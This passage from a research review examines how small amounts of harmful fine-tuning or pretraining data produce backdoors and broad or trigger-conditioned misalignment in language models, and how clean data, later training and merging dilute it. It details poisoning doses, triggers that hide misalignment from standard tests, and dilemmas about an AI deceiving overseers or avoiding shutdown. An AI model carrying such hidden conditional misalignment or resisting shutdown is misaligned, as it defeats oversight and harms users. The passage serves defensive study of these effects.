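In the GPT-4o runs, the model trained on more bad examples, and a higher share of them, ended up better behaved. Training on 140 correct examples at the end achieved what mixing in 1,500 did not. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to prioritize checking the data used near the end of training.

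A model can have a low misalignment rate after such a repair and still differ from the original. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the habit of writing insecure code had outlasted the broader misalignment. Other work has found misalignment that survives benign training and reappears in particular contexts.

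The speed of the repair may also depend on superficial features of the clean data. *An Emergent Mirage* trained a model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. Forty pieces of good advice were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers turned out to be much longer than the bad ones. With the lengths matched, the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again, and the paper attributes most of the apparent speed of the first repair to the difference in length.

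## What the clean data teach

A hundred thousand harmless instructions did almost nothing to stop Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from learning a backdoor, but GPT-4o showed no measurable misalignment after training on 300 pieces of bad health advice mixed with 5,700 correct ones. The comparison is loose, because nobody has shown that those 300 would have caused misalignment on their own. There is still a plausible reason why clean examples might protect a model against a broad trait but not against a backdoor.

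A training example tends to change the weights most when the model gives it a low probability. A model with a backdoor still answers ordinary prompts normally, so training on ordinary examples corrects little. A model that has turned malicious on every topic gives ordinary good answers too low a probability, so training on them pushes it back toward normal behavior.

Clean examples are neutral data if they are unrelated to the behaviour that the bad examples teach, and opposing data if they show the opposite behaviour in situations where the bad behaviour could have appeared. The same friendly conversation can be neutral towards a backdoor and opposing towards general malice. Clean web text almost never contains an attacker's trigger, so nearly all of it is neutral towards the backdoor.

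Clean data can also weaken a backdoor by directly contradicting it. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch to German despite 9,910 unrelated clean examples, but 100 corrective examples largely undid this. The corrective examples were probably more effective because they came last in training, but the result still suggests that the content of clean examples can matter much more than their number.

### A toy model

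A simple formula shows how this difference could produce a constant count in one case and a constant share in the other. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. Suppose each bad example pushes the model towards the behaviour by an amount a, each clean example pushes it back by k, and the behaviour appears when the net push reaches a threshold t:

a × b − k × c ≥ t

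The number of bad examples needed is then

b = (t + k × c) / a

For neutral data, k is zero, so the clean examples drop out of the formula. The table uses a = 1 and t = 200, and compares neutral data with opposing data (k = 0.25).

| Clean examples | Bad examples needed, neutral data | Share | Bad examples needed, opposing data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 16.7% | 450 | 31.0% |
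| 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | 2,700 | 21.3% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% | 25,200 | 20.1% |

With opposing data, the threshold matters less as the dataset grows, and the required share approaches k / (a + k), which is 20% here. Below 800 clean examples, the threshold accounts for more than half of the requirement, so an experiment that small could make a trait appear to depend on the absolute count.

The German backdoor gives a rough idea of how small k can be. GPT-3.5-turbo needed between 50 and 90 bad examples at every dataset size, so adding 99,000 clean examples raised the requirement by at most 40. On this model, one of those clean examples has no more than about 1/2,500 of the effect of a bad one.

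If there are always as many opposing examples as bad ones, as there were with the refusals in the Llama runs, the required number of bad examples becomes t / (a − k), or about 267 with the numbers above. This number is constant even though every refusal pushes against the behaviour.

### Published models of accumulating evidence

Similar formulas exist for in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt and its weights stay the same. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers that fit a persona such as a psychopath. They also steered the model by adding a persona direction to its activations. Their formula for the log-odds that the model adopts the persona is

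log-odds = L₀ + s × m + γ × N^(1−α)

Here L₀ is the log-odds before any examples or steering, m is the strength of the steering and s its effect, N is the number of examples, and γ is how much evidence they carry. The exponent, with α between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less. The persona takes over when the log-odds pass zero. Without steering, that happens at

N* = (−L₀ / γ)^(1/(1−α))

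So −L₀ serves as the threshold t. The formula's predictions correlated with held-out behaviour at 0.98 on average across five personas, and its predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97.

All the examples in these prompts fitted the persona, so the experiments did not test opposing data. The underlying theory scores a persona by the number of answers that don't fit it, which implies that a contrary answer would subtract as much as a fitting answer adds. Before the discount for repeated examples, this is the toy model with k = a, and the required share tends to 50%.

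*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses nearly the same formula for a different in-context task and proposes that more complex hypotheses start with lower log-odds. In the toy model, a complex behaviour would have a higher t, which fits the finding that backdoors with complicated triggers need more bad examples.

The toy model's weakest assumption is that every opposing example subtracts the same amount. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026) analyses a similar problem in language learning, where a learner must decide how much to conclude from never hearing a construction. If the learner knows that speakers would use it at a fixed rate θ₀, the probability of n omissions in a row is (1 − θ₀)ⁿ, and the evidence against the construction grows in proportion to n. If the rate is constant but unknown, the evidence grows only with the logarithm of n, because many omissions may just mean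 that the rate is low.

Good answers could work simply as cases where the bad behaviour is absent. A thousand of them are hard to reconcile with a character who always gives malicious advice, but not with one who does so occasionally. Suppose the opposing term in the toy model grows with the logarithm of the number of clean examples, and we scale it so that 1,000 clean examples give the same requirement of 450 bad ones. The requirement then rises to about 530 at 10,000 clean examples and 620 at 100,000, where it is only 0.6% of the dataset. So even if clean data oppose the bad behaviour, the required share of bad examples may not be constant.

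Whether any of this applies to fine-tuning depends on why the effects of narrow training spread. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* contrasts two explanations. In the inference account, bad examples are evidence about the kind of author who wrote them, and training revises a general representation of that author. In the accumulation account, the spread is a by-product of optimisation, because some weight changes that help with the narrow task also affect other behaviour. Formulas for evidence fit the inference account better. Wang and colleagues mention earlier fine-tuning research suggesting that models can infer general properties of the process that produced their training data.

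The paper on persona subspaces also complicates the idea of opposing data. It calculates how the first training step would change Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's preference for misaligned over aligned answers. A step on harmless chat pointed slightly more towards the misaligned answers than a step on insecure code did (cosine similarities of 0.023 and 0.019). It is unknown why both steps pointed that way, but the result suggests that chat does not oppose misalignment from the first step, and may do so only after the model's answers have got worse. In that case, k would change during training.

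### Insecure code among ordinary chat

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues provide the most useful test of how clean data affect a broad trait in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They mixed insecure code with chat, in shares from 0% to 100%, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for one epoch in batches of four. The chat paired everyday requests with helpful answers written by GPT-4.1.

They then asked each model eight standard questions and collected 100 answers per question. They did this once without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and once with a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string. The Python instruction is harmless, but it makes the questions look more like the insecure-code data.

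| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned, standard prompts | Misaligned, coding-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | At most 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | At most 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | At most 2.1% | 43.3% |

This is conditional misalignment, which is emergent misalignment that appears only when the prompt resembles the bad training data. The misalignment is still broad, since the models gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on topics unrelated to code. Models trained on mixtures with only 5% insecure code also gave some misaligned answers to the coding-style prompt.

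Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* that with no chat in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard prompts 20% of the time. Making a tenth of the data chat therefore seems to have removed almost all of the visible effect. The toy model can reproduce this at every dataset size only if each chat example outweighs at least nine pieces of insecure code. More plausibly, the chat examples taught GPT-4o which kinds of prompt the bad behaviour doesn't apply to, and a small number were enough.

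Secure code seems to protect less well than chat. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when fine-tuned on a mixture of 75% insecure and 25% secure code. The comparison with chat is only suggestive, because the test questions and graders differed. But weaker protection from secure code would make sense if clean data mainly affect behaviour on prompts like their own, since general test questions resemble chat much more than they resemble coding tasks.

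Dubiński and colleagues explain their results by splitting the effect of fine-tuning into two parts, a change in the model's general tendencies and a set of tendencies tied to features of the prompt. The toy model can include both if each has its own constants:

general tendency = a₁ × b − k₁ × c

conditional tendency = a₂ × b − k₂ × c

Ordinary chat counteracts the general tendency, so k₁ is large. It contains no coding cues, so it barely affects the conditional tendency and k₂ is close to zero. Diluting insecure code with chat therefore changes where the misalignment appears more than whether the model learned it. Pallakonda and colleagues saw a similar division between learning a backdoor and keeping it tied to its trigger.

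If this is right, the conditional tendency should depend on the count of bad examples and hardly at all on their share. The experiment can't confirm that because its description omits the total number of examples in each mixture. If every mixture had the same total, the count rose with the share. The results do show a weak response to dose. Raising the share from 20% to 90% multiplied the rate on coding-style prompts by only 1.1 for GPT-4o and 1.4 for GPT-4.1, so most of the effect was already there at 20%.

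Chat may also weaken the conditional tendency somewhat. Dubiński and colleagues note that when GPT-4o trains on insecure code alone, prompts that evoke coding raise its misalignment rate from 20% to 65%. If those prompts are comparable to the Python instruction, adding 10% chat cut the rate from 65% to 25%, a large drop for data that should be neutral.

Results for individual questions were less regular than the average. When the researchers offered GPT-4o one wish, at any cost, misalignment under the coding-style prompt peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined. Chance is unlikely to explain this pattern, because the researchers trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. Neither part of the toy model can produce such a decline, because more bad examples always mean a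 stronger push when the total is constant. A threshold measured on a few questions may therefore not hold for others.

The main result held for another model and another kind of bad data. After training on insecure code mixed with chat, DeepSeek-V3.1 also looked aligned on standard questions but not on coding-style prompts. When the bad data were poor security advice instead, misalignment appeared if the prompt asked for an explanation suitable for a beginner.

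### Poisonous recipes

Chat and insecure code differ in almost every respect, so a model can easily tell them apart. Dubiński and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which both the clean and the bad examples were recipes. The recipes for fish and seafood contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the others were safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.

At a 20% share, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some to sea-related versions of them. The rate was 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 1.4% for a question about a seafood dinner party. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, was the same as before fine-tuning.

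The dataset's size limits how many bad examples each mixture could contain. The researchers started with 3,000 fish dishes and 3,000 others, so unless they repeated recipes, a mixture could contain at most 3,000 clean ones. The number of poisonous recipes was therefore at most 333 at a 10% share, 750 at 20% and 1,285 at 30%. Conditional misalignment appeared even with the 10% mixture, so a few hundred bad examples were enough to produce it.

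The safe recipes did not confine the misalignment equally well in both models. The paper's main text reports no misalignment on generic prompts for any of the recipe mixtures, but its appendix shows GPT-4.1 giving misaligned answers to several generic questions at a share of only 10%, and more at 30%. The two-part toy model would predict this if the safe recipes oppose the general tendency only weakly. The recipes show the model being helpful with cooking, which is not closely related to generic questions such as those about ruling the world.

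### Clean training afterwards

Clean data reduced conditional misalignment much more when they came after the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 chat examples. After 10,000, the misalignment rate was close to zero on standard prompts and 0.41% with the coding-style prompt.

The paper emphasises that 0.41% is about ten times the rate on standard prompts, and that most of the remaining misalignment came from two of the eight questions. But 0.41% is also less than a fiftieth of the 22.3% that GPT-4o reached when the insecure code was mixed into the chat data at a 20% share. The standard insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples, so insecure code made up about 37.5% of the data in the sequential run, which still ended with far less conditional misalignment than the mixed run.

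Chat with no coding cues must therefore have some effect on the conditional tendency. In a shuffled run, bad examples keep reinforcing that tendency until the end, whereas a long stretch of chat alone lets it fade. The backdoor in Llama faded in the same way during training on 100,000 harmless instructions. The fading was less complete in DeepSeek-V3.1, which still showed conditional misalignment after about 43,000 chat examples. A quick repair, such as the 35-step one reported by Wang and colleagues, therefore needs testing on prompts that resemble the bad data.

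### Confinement without clean data

Training can tie a broad trait to a particular kind of prompt even without clean data. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three open models only on harmful medical advice. Every training prompt asked for the reply in an unusual format, and that instruction acted as the trigger.

| Model | Misaligned without the trigger | Misaligned with the trigger |
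|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Adding clean medical advice without the trigger made little difference. The rates were then 0.2% to 0.5% without the trigger and 11.8% to 21.8% with it. Saxena concludes that mixing good and bad data plays no role in confining the misalignment. However, the dose of clean data was small, with only 423 clean examples to 1,247 harmful ones. The models also already behaved well on ordinary prompts before fine-tuning, and training on prompts that all contained the same instruction did little to push them to behave differently on other prompts.

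Misalignment was less confined to the trigger for other topics. After training on risky financial advice with a trigger and no clean data, the three models gave misaligned answers to between 6.25% and 16.25% of prompts without the trigger. For dangerous sports advice, the range was 1.25% to 2.5%. Saxena suggests that financial ideas overlap more with general knowledge and are harder to isolate. All the finance and sports rates are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that they come from 80 answers each, not the 400 the paper gives as its sample size. The 16.25% rate would then represent 13 answers, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, but some misalignment clearly occurred without the trigger.

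Rewording the trigger weakened the effect but did not remove it. Two paraphrases of the formatting instruction produced misalignment rates of 11.2% and 10.0% in Qwen, compared with 21.8% for the original wording. The model had apparently learned a condition broader than the exact wording.

*Conditional misalignment* gives another example without clean data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had explicitly requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The model looked aligned on standard prompts, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question had a similar classroom framing. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect (0.3%). *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports from seven experimental set-ups that models often learn to treat patterns in the training data as conditions for showing a trait.

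These results weaken the claim that clean data create the boundary, but clean data could still strengthen it. Insecure code always comes with a coding request, which a model could in principle learn as the condition. Yet GPT-4o's misalignment was absent on standard prompts only when the training data included some chat. An explicit instruction repeated in every prompt is probably an easier condition to learn than a topic. Saxena's finance models would be a good test of whether clean data strengthen the boundary, because they show some misalignment without the trigger, which clean data could remove.

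If a feature shared by the bad examples helps confine a trait, removing that feature should make the trait spread more widely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports such a result for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four domains produced more broad misalignment than two comparisons could jointly explain. One combined the weight changes from separate training runs, and the other used equally varied harmless data. The four-domain data have no single topic, so a model can't easily make the behaviour conditional on one. The paper takes the result as evidence that the domains share one underlying persona structure, which is also a reasonable explanation.

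### Do triggered traits need fewer bad examples?

If clean data are neutral towards a triggered trait, it should take fewer bad examples to make a model misaligned only when a trigger is present than to make it misaligned on every prompt. Tennant, Timm and colleagues report some evidence for this in *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 3,000 pieces of insecure code whose prompts carried one tag and 3,000 pieces of secure code whose prompts carried another. The model then gave misaligned answers to general questions that carried the insecure-code tag. They point out that the original study used 6,000 pieces of insecure code.

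This is weak evidence that fewer examples are needed. The original study used a dataset of 6,000 examples but did not establish that number as the minimum, and Tennant and colleagues did not train a model on 3,000 untagged pieces of insecure code for comparison. Their run on the full 6,000, with one training seed and 30 answers per question, gave a misalignment rate of about 6%, compared with 20% in the original study. That much variation between runs would make it hard to detect a modest difference in the number of examples needed.

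The experiment with 90 facts that match Hitler's biography gives stronger evidence that small triggered doses can change a model's behavior. Dubiński and colleagues retested a version of it in which GPT-4.1 trained on the 90 facts and 3,000 ordinary examples for seven epochs. The questions for all 90 facts asked for an unusual answer format. The models behaved normally unless the test question also asked for that format. When it did, they gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of their answers to the standard questions were misaligned.

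Training on 90 distinct bad examples, 2.9% of the data, produced a broad trait that appeared when a trigger was present. That share is far below the 25% at which incorrect health advice caused visible misalignment in GPT-4o. We can't attribute the whole difference to the trigger, because the facts in the bad examples point to one notorious person, and the model trained on each fact seven times. A direct test would train models on the same bad examples with and without a trigger, gradually increasing the number of bad examples while keeping the clean data the same.

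### Dilution by merging

Developers can also dilute a trait after training, by merging two fine-tuned versions of a model. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, did this with LoRA add-ons that made Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B broadly misaligned. They averaged the weight changes of two add-ons:

merged change = (1 − λ) × misaligned add-on + λ × other add-on

The mixing weight λ sets how strong the dilution is. The other add-on was trained either on a harmless, unrelated task or on a different kind of harmful advice, which had caused the same broad misalignment. The table gives the share of the original broad misalignment that remained.

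| Model | Other add-on | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Harmless | 78% | 37% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Also misaligned | 89% | 83% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless | 77% | 19% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Also misaligned | 92% | 88% | 92% |

When the partner was harmless, broad misalignment faded before the narrow behaviour that the add-on learned directly. For Qwen trained on bad medical advice, 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the narrow behaviour remained at λ = 0.4. Across all the main runs and two further harmless partners, the narrow behaviour persisted significantly more in 44 of 56 comparisons and significantly less in none.

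This result is especially relevant to conditional misalignment because they tested the narrow behaviour by moving the eight standard questions into the setting of the bad data. The medical version, for example, asks about being bored in a hospital. Dubiński and colleagues did much the same with their fishing questions. Diluting the weights therefore had a similar effect to diluting the data, in that misalignment disappeared from general prompts but persisted on prompts that resembled the harmful training.

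The causes may differ, because merging directly shrinks the misaligned weight change. Even merging in an add-on of random numbers reduced the medical Qwen model's broad misalignment to 38% of its original level and its narrow behaviour to 67%. If a broad trait needs a larger weight change than the narrow behaviour, any such shrinking would weaken the broad trait first, even without opposing data.

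For most of these comparisons, Zhou and Rodolà scaled the partner's weight change to the same size as the misaligned one. When they left one strongly aligned add-on unscaled, a 10% mixture removed both the broad and the narrow misalignment.

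## Whether the constant-count result carries over to broad traits

In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, 250 documents planted a backdoor in models of every size tested. It is natural to wonder whether a fixed and similarly small number of documents could shift a large model's whole character. That inference needs up to four premises:

1. The number of bad examples, not their share, determines whether a model learns a triggered behaviour.
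2. Models learn broad traits in the same way as triggered behaviours.
3. The rest of the training data does not push back against the trait.
4. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for any dilution in their larger training sets.

If clean data had no effect, the first three would be enough. The fourth is a fallback in case clean data dilute the bad examples somewhat.

There is good evidence that triggered behaviours depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, at least for simple behaviours in models with up to 13 billion parameters. One objection to extending this result to broad traits is that a character is much more complex than a switch to gibberish. More complex backdoors do need more examples, such as the 750 or more in the agent experiments of Pallakonda and colleagues. But the number of examples still predicted success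 better than their share in those experiments, so complexity seems to raise the number needed without making it proportional to the size of the dataset. A broad trait might therefore need thousands of documents instead of hundreds, which would still be a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus.

### Selecting a persona or building one

A backdoor links one trigger to one kind of response, whereas a malicious character affects answers on every subject. A model that had to learn the whole character from the bad examples would presumably need many of them. The opposing view is that pretraining has already taught the model what malicious characters are like, so the bad examples only have to make one of them the default.

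*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* has the most direct evidence for the second view. The researcher ran the same responses through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, before any harmful fine-tuning. One system prompt described the speaker as dangerously reckless, and the other described the speaker as careful. Because the responses were identical, any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker.

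For each of four topics, the researcher summarised these differences as a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activations. The subspaces for different topics overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces. The model therefore represents a reckless speaker in much the same way whether the topic is code or sport.

Two interventions tested whether this shared structure causes misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad data normally led to 27.7% misaligned answers. Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced this to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model's activations, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers while nearly all answers stayed coherent.

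These results make it likely that, in this model, training on bad data activates a structure that was already there. They don't show how many examples that takes. The removal result is ambiguous because the model also stopped giving bad advice on the training topic, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play any bad character. The paper doesn't establish whether pretraining or later safety training created the structure.

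The same paper shows that harmless data can easily look harmful on a sensitive measure. In the four-domain experiment, the researcher measured the log-probability the model gave to a set of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, after training on the bad mixture and after training on a matched benign one. The bad mixture raised the log-probability by 128.2 nats on average and the benign mixture by 115.2, where each extra nat multiplies a probability by e, or about 2.7. The increases are this large because they are summed over every token in an answer.

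About 90% of the rise therefore also occurred with harmless data. The remaining 13 nats still correspond to a factor of more than 400,000 in the probability of a whole answer. Graders also judged 26.9% of answers misaligned after the bad mixture, compared with 1.0% after the benign one. Researchers who looked only at log-probabilities at low doses could easily mistake a general effect of fine-tuning for the beginning of a bad persona.

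The bad mixture contained about 230,000 tokens, roughly half as many as the 250 documents in the pretraining runs. Very little bad text can therefore produce a broad trait when the model trains on nothing else. Because one figure comes from fine-tuning and the other from pretraining, they don't establish a common threshold, but they do suggest that the amount of bad text needed is not the main reason to doubt that the constant-count result carries over to broad traits.

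Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful training damages a model's ability to represent distinct characters, in addition to any shift towards a darker one. They had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating on 19% of questions before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its characters' answers also became less consistent when the same question was repeated.

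Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They asked each fine-tuned model 100 times who it was, and most of the misaligned models gave many unrelated answers and often failed to identify themselves correctly. They conclude that the training destabilises the aligned character rather than installing a coherent bad one.

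This matters for dose because damage may depend on dose differently than selection does. When Halder and colleagues corrupted pretraining text, the general damage to the model depended on the corrupted share. If emergent misalignment is partly damage of this kind, that part might also depend on the share. But benign training caused much of the inconsistency that Costa and Vicente measured. The two views are also compatible, since a model can be both less stable and more inclined towards a particular persona, and neither view's experiments varied the dose.

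### The same bad examples with clean data added

Ordinary clean data hardly affect a backdoor but do seem to counteract a general disposition to give malicious answers. The most direct test is to keep the number of bad examples constant, add clean ones and measure the broad trait. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) did this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, although they were looking for a cheap safeguard for companies that sell fine-tuning services.

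The experiments used two sizes of Qwen2.5, fine-tuned on 5,400 bad examples about code, law, medicine or security. Some runs also included harmless requests and answers, chosen at random from a general instruction dataset. The number of harmless examples ranged from 1% to 50% of the number of bad ones, and the main comparison used 5%, or 270 examples. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, each asked in three formats.

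| Bad data | 7B, no clean data | 7B, 270 clean examples | 32B, no clean data | 32B, 270 clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.6% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.3% | 40.8% | 3.2% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 4.4% | 35.4% | 11.3% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.4% | 40.8% | 5.3% |

Adding the 270 clean examples reduced misalignment by 68% to 95%. The number of bad examples stayed the same, and training grew by only about 17 steps, from 338 to 355, so neither can explain the drop. In Souly and colleagues' Llama runs, by contrast, a hundredfold increase in harmless instructions hardly weakened the backdoor.

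A share threshold doesn't explain the results well either. The clean examples lowered the bad share from 100% to 95.2%, so the threshold would have to lie between those values. But Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became misaligned when 25% of the health advice it was trained on was incorrect. The two experiments used different models and different clean data. Wang and colleagues used correct health advice, while Kaczér and colleagues used general instructions, which they note worked better than the same-domain data had for Wang and colleagues.

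They tested the importance of content directly by choosing the 270 clean examples more carefully. For each candidate, they compared the loss of several misaligned models with that of the original aligned model, where a higher loss means that the model finds the answer less probable:

score = (average misaligned loss − aligned loss) / (aligned loss + ε)

The small constant ε stops answers with an unusually low aligned loss from dominating the ranking. An answer scores high if it is likely under the aligned model but unlikely under a misaligned one. Refusals made the models less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues removed them and trained on the highest-scoring examples that remained. With the medical data, misalignment in the 7B model fell to 1.5%, compared with 4.4% for random clean examples. With the legal data, it fell to 0.8%, compared with 2.3% for random clean examples.

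The selected and random runs had the same number and share of bad examples and the same number of training steps, so no formula based only on those three quantities could predict the difference between their results. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the large drops appear for both model sizes and all four kinds of bad data.

An answer had to be coherent to count as misaligned, so a less coherent model could appear better behaved. In the 7B security runs, adding random clean data raised incoherence from 19.4% to 26.1%. That increase of about 7 points is too small to explain a 25-point fall in misalignment, and in the other three domains incoherence fell or rose only slightly.

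The clean examples did not prevent the model from learning the bad behaviour. On medical questions like those in the training data, the 7B model gave misaligned answers 52.0% of the time with clean data and 51.7% without. For legal questions, the rates were 21.2% and 22.7%. The clean data mainly stopped the behaviour from spreading to general questions, and some conditional misalignment probably remained on prompts closer to the training topics.

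Broad misalignment seems to survive dilution much better when it depends on a trigger. Saxena found that adding about one clean example for every three harmful ones hardly changed the misalignment rate with the trigger present. Kaczér and colleagues added only one for every twenty and removed most of the misalignment that did not depend on a trigger. The two experiments used different clean data, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that backdoors survive clean data more because of the trigger than because the behaviour is narrow.

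Clean examples can weaken a broad trait even when they have no obvious connection to character. Tagade and colleagues made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on unpopular aesthetic tastes, then trained it further on 2,000 general-knowledge questions. The average of four misalignment measures fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. Correct medical or financial advice worked about as well. In each case the clean examples came after the bad ones, which makes them more effective.

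In another experiment, Tagade and colleagues mixed clean examples in with the bad ones, at shares from 1% to 33%. Clean examples in which the model answers questions about itself protected the model better than general instructions did. The premise that the rest of the data doesn't counteract the bad examples therefore fails in fine-tuning, where nearly any normal assistant answer may reinforce the normal assistant character.

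### When neutral data still dilute

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that even neutral data can prevent a model from learning. This weakens one possible defence of the inference, which is that web text is different because most pretraining documents don't show an assistant answering questions and so may be neutral towards its character.

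They wrote biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and mixed them with web text. Nothing in the web text contradicted the biographies. They then trained models on these mixtures and asked the models to complete the facts.

A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% of its training data or less. At 40%, its accuracy jumped to 80%. Gu and colleagues then trained the same model four times as long with biographies at 20% of the data, so that it saw each one about 200 times. Accuracy stayed near zero, although the successful run at 40% had only about half as many exposures. A 70-million-parameter model also learned almost nothing at 20%, even after around 3,000 exposures to each biography.

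In these runs, the share clearly mattered more than the count. Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model can store only so much information, so training uses the space for whatever reduces the overall loss most. Let M be the model's capacity, r the share of biographies, and p how often one particular fact comes up within them. Storing one more bit about that fact reduces the average loss by

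r × p

If the loss on web text is C + A × M^(−α), spending the same capacity on web text reduces the average loss by

(1 − r) × α × A × M^(−α−1)

The model should learn the facts only when capacity is more useful for storing them than for modeling web text. This creates a critical mixing ratio, below which every bit of capacity is more useful for web text. More repetitions at the same ratio don't help, because they don't change how useful capacity is for either.

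The theory also explains why training on fewer biographies can raise accuracy. When Gu and colleagues trained the 410-million-parameter model on a random half of the biographies, its accuracy rose from almost zero to 37%. Each remaining biography appeared more often, which made it worth storing. One fact's share of the data therefore mattered more than the share taken up by biographies as a whole.

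Capacity probably doesn't limit a backdoor, because a backdoor is a single rule rather than millions of separate facts. In the failed runs with the smallest model, each biography made up about 0.00006% of the text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of Souly and colleagues' largest corpus, and the model trained on that corpus was nearly 200 times as large as the smallest model in the biography runs. Since larger models can learn rarer facts, the backdoor was probably far above the critical frequency.

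Whether the same is true of a broad trait depends on how the model learns it. Making an existing persona the default should take little capacity, so neutral text might not dilute it in this way. If the trait consists of many separate habits, each habit could fall below its own critical frequency. The effect is not limited to memorising facts, since Gu and colleagues found a similar jump when they taught models to calculate the slope of a line. However, they did not test anything like a character.

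### Larger models and larger corpora

Larger models might still make up for dilution by learning more from each bad example, as Bowen and colleagues' 2024 poisoning results suggest. For broad traits, we can compare two sizes of Qwen2.5 trained on the same 5,400 bad examples with no clean data. The 32B model was between 1.6 and 1.8 times as misaligned as the 7B model for law, medicine and security, and about equally misaligned for code. This fits the correlation between size and misalignment that Schreiber and Goldstein reported.

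The 32B model also stayed more misaligned than the smaller model after Kaczér and colleagues added the 270 clean examples, but size had much less effect than the clean data. With legal advice, making the model more than four times as large multiplied the misalignment rate by 1.6, while adding 5% clean data to the 32B run divided it by almost 13. On this evidence, a larger model's greater susceptibility could not offset a clean dataset that grows in proportion to the model, at least when the clean data are helpful answers.

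That is still an indirect test of the premise, because Kaczér and colleagues measured how misaligned each model became at a constant dose rather than how many bad examples each one needed to reach a given rate. If the smaller model had nearly reached its maximum rate, for instance, the two models could need similar numbers of examples to reach a low rate and still differ at 5,400 examples. A direct test would vary the number of bad examples at each model size.

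The biography experiments show how an offset might work in pretraining. According to the theory, the critical frequency of a fact is proportional to M^(−α−1), where M is model size. Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of about −1.15, so a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

If developers increase the training text in proportion to the size of the model, the number of times a fact must appear is this frequency multiplied by something proportional to M:

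required count ∝ M^(−1.15) × M = M^(−0.15)

Over the 22-fold range of models in the 250-document experiment, this count would fall by a little over a third. Gu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and their theory assumes that models have trained for a long time. But the calculation shows that a behaviour could depend entirely on its frequency in the data and still need a nearly constant count when models and corpora grow together.

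Experiments that add clean data to a single model avoid this ambiguity. In the closest experiment on broad traits, by Kaczér and colleagues, the clean data had a large effect.

### Dispositions learned in pretraining

Fine-tuning experiments may exaggerate how strongly clean data counteract harmful data, because their clean examples are usually helpful assistant answers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether pretraining documents about AI systems change how a model later behaves as an AI assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI.

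Each of 2,671 questions about dilemmas, such as whether to deceive an overseer or avoid being shut down, had matching synthetic documents in which an AI faces a similar choice. The AI chose the misaligned action in one set of documents and the aligned action in the other. Both sets included news articles, research papers and science fiction. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents and tested whether the effect generalised. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any further training.

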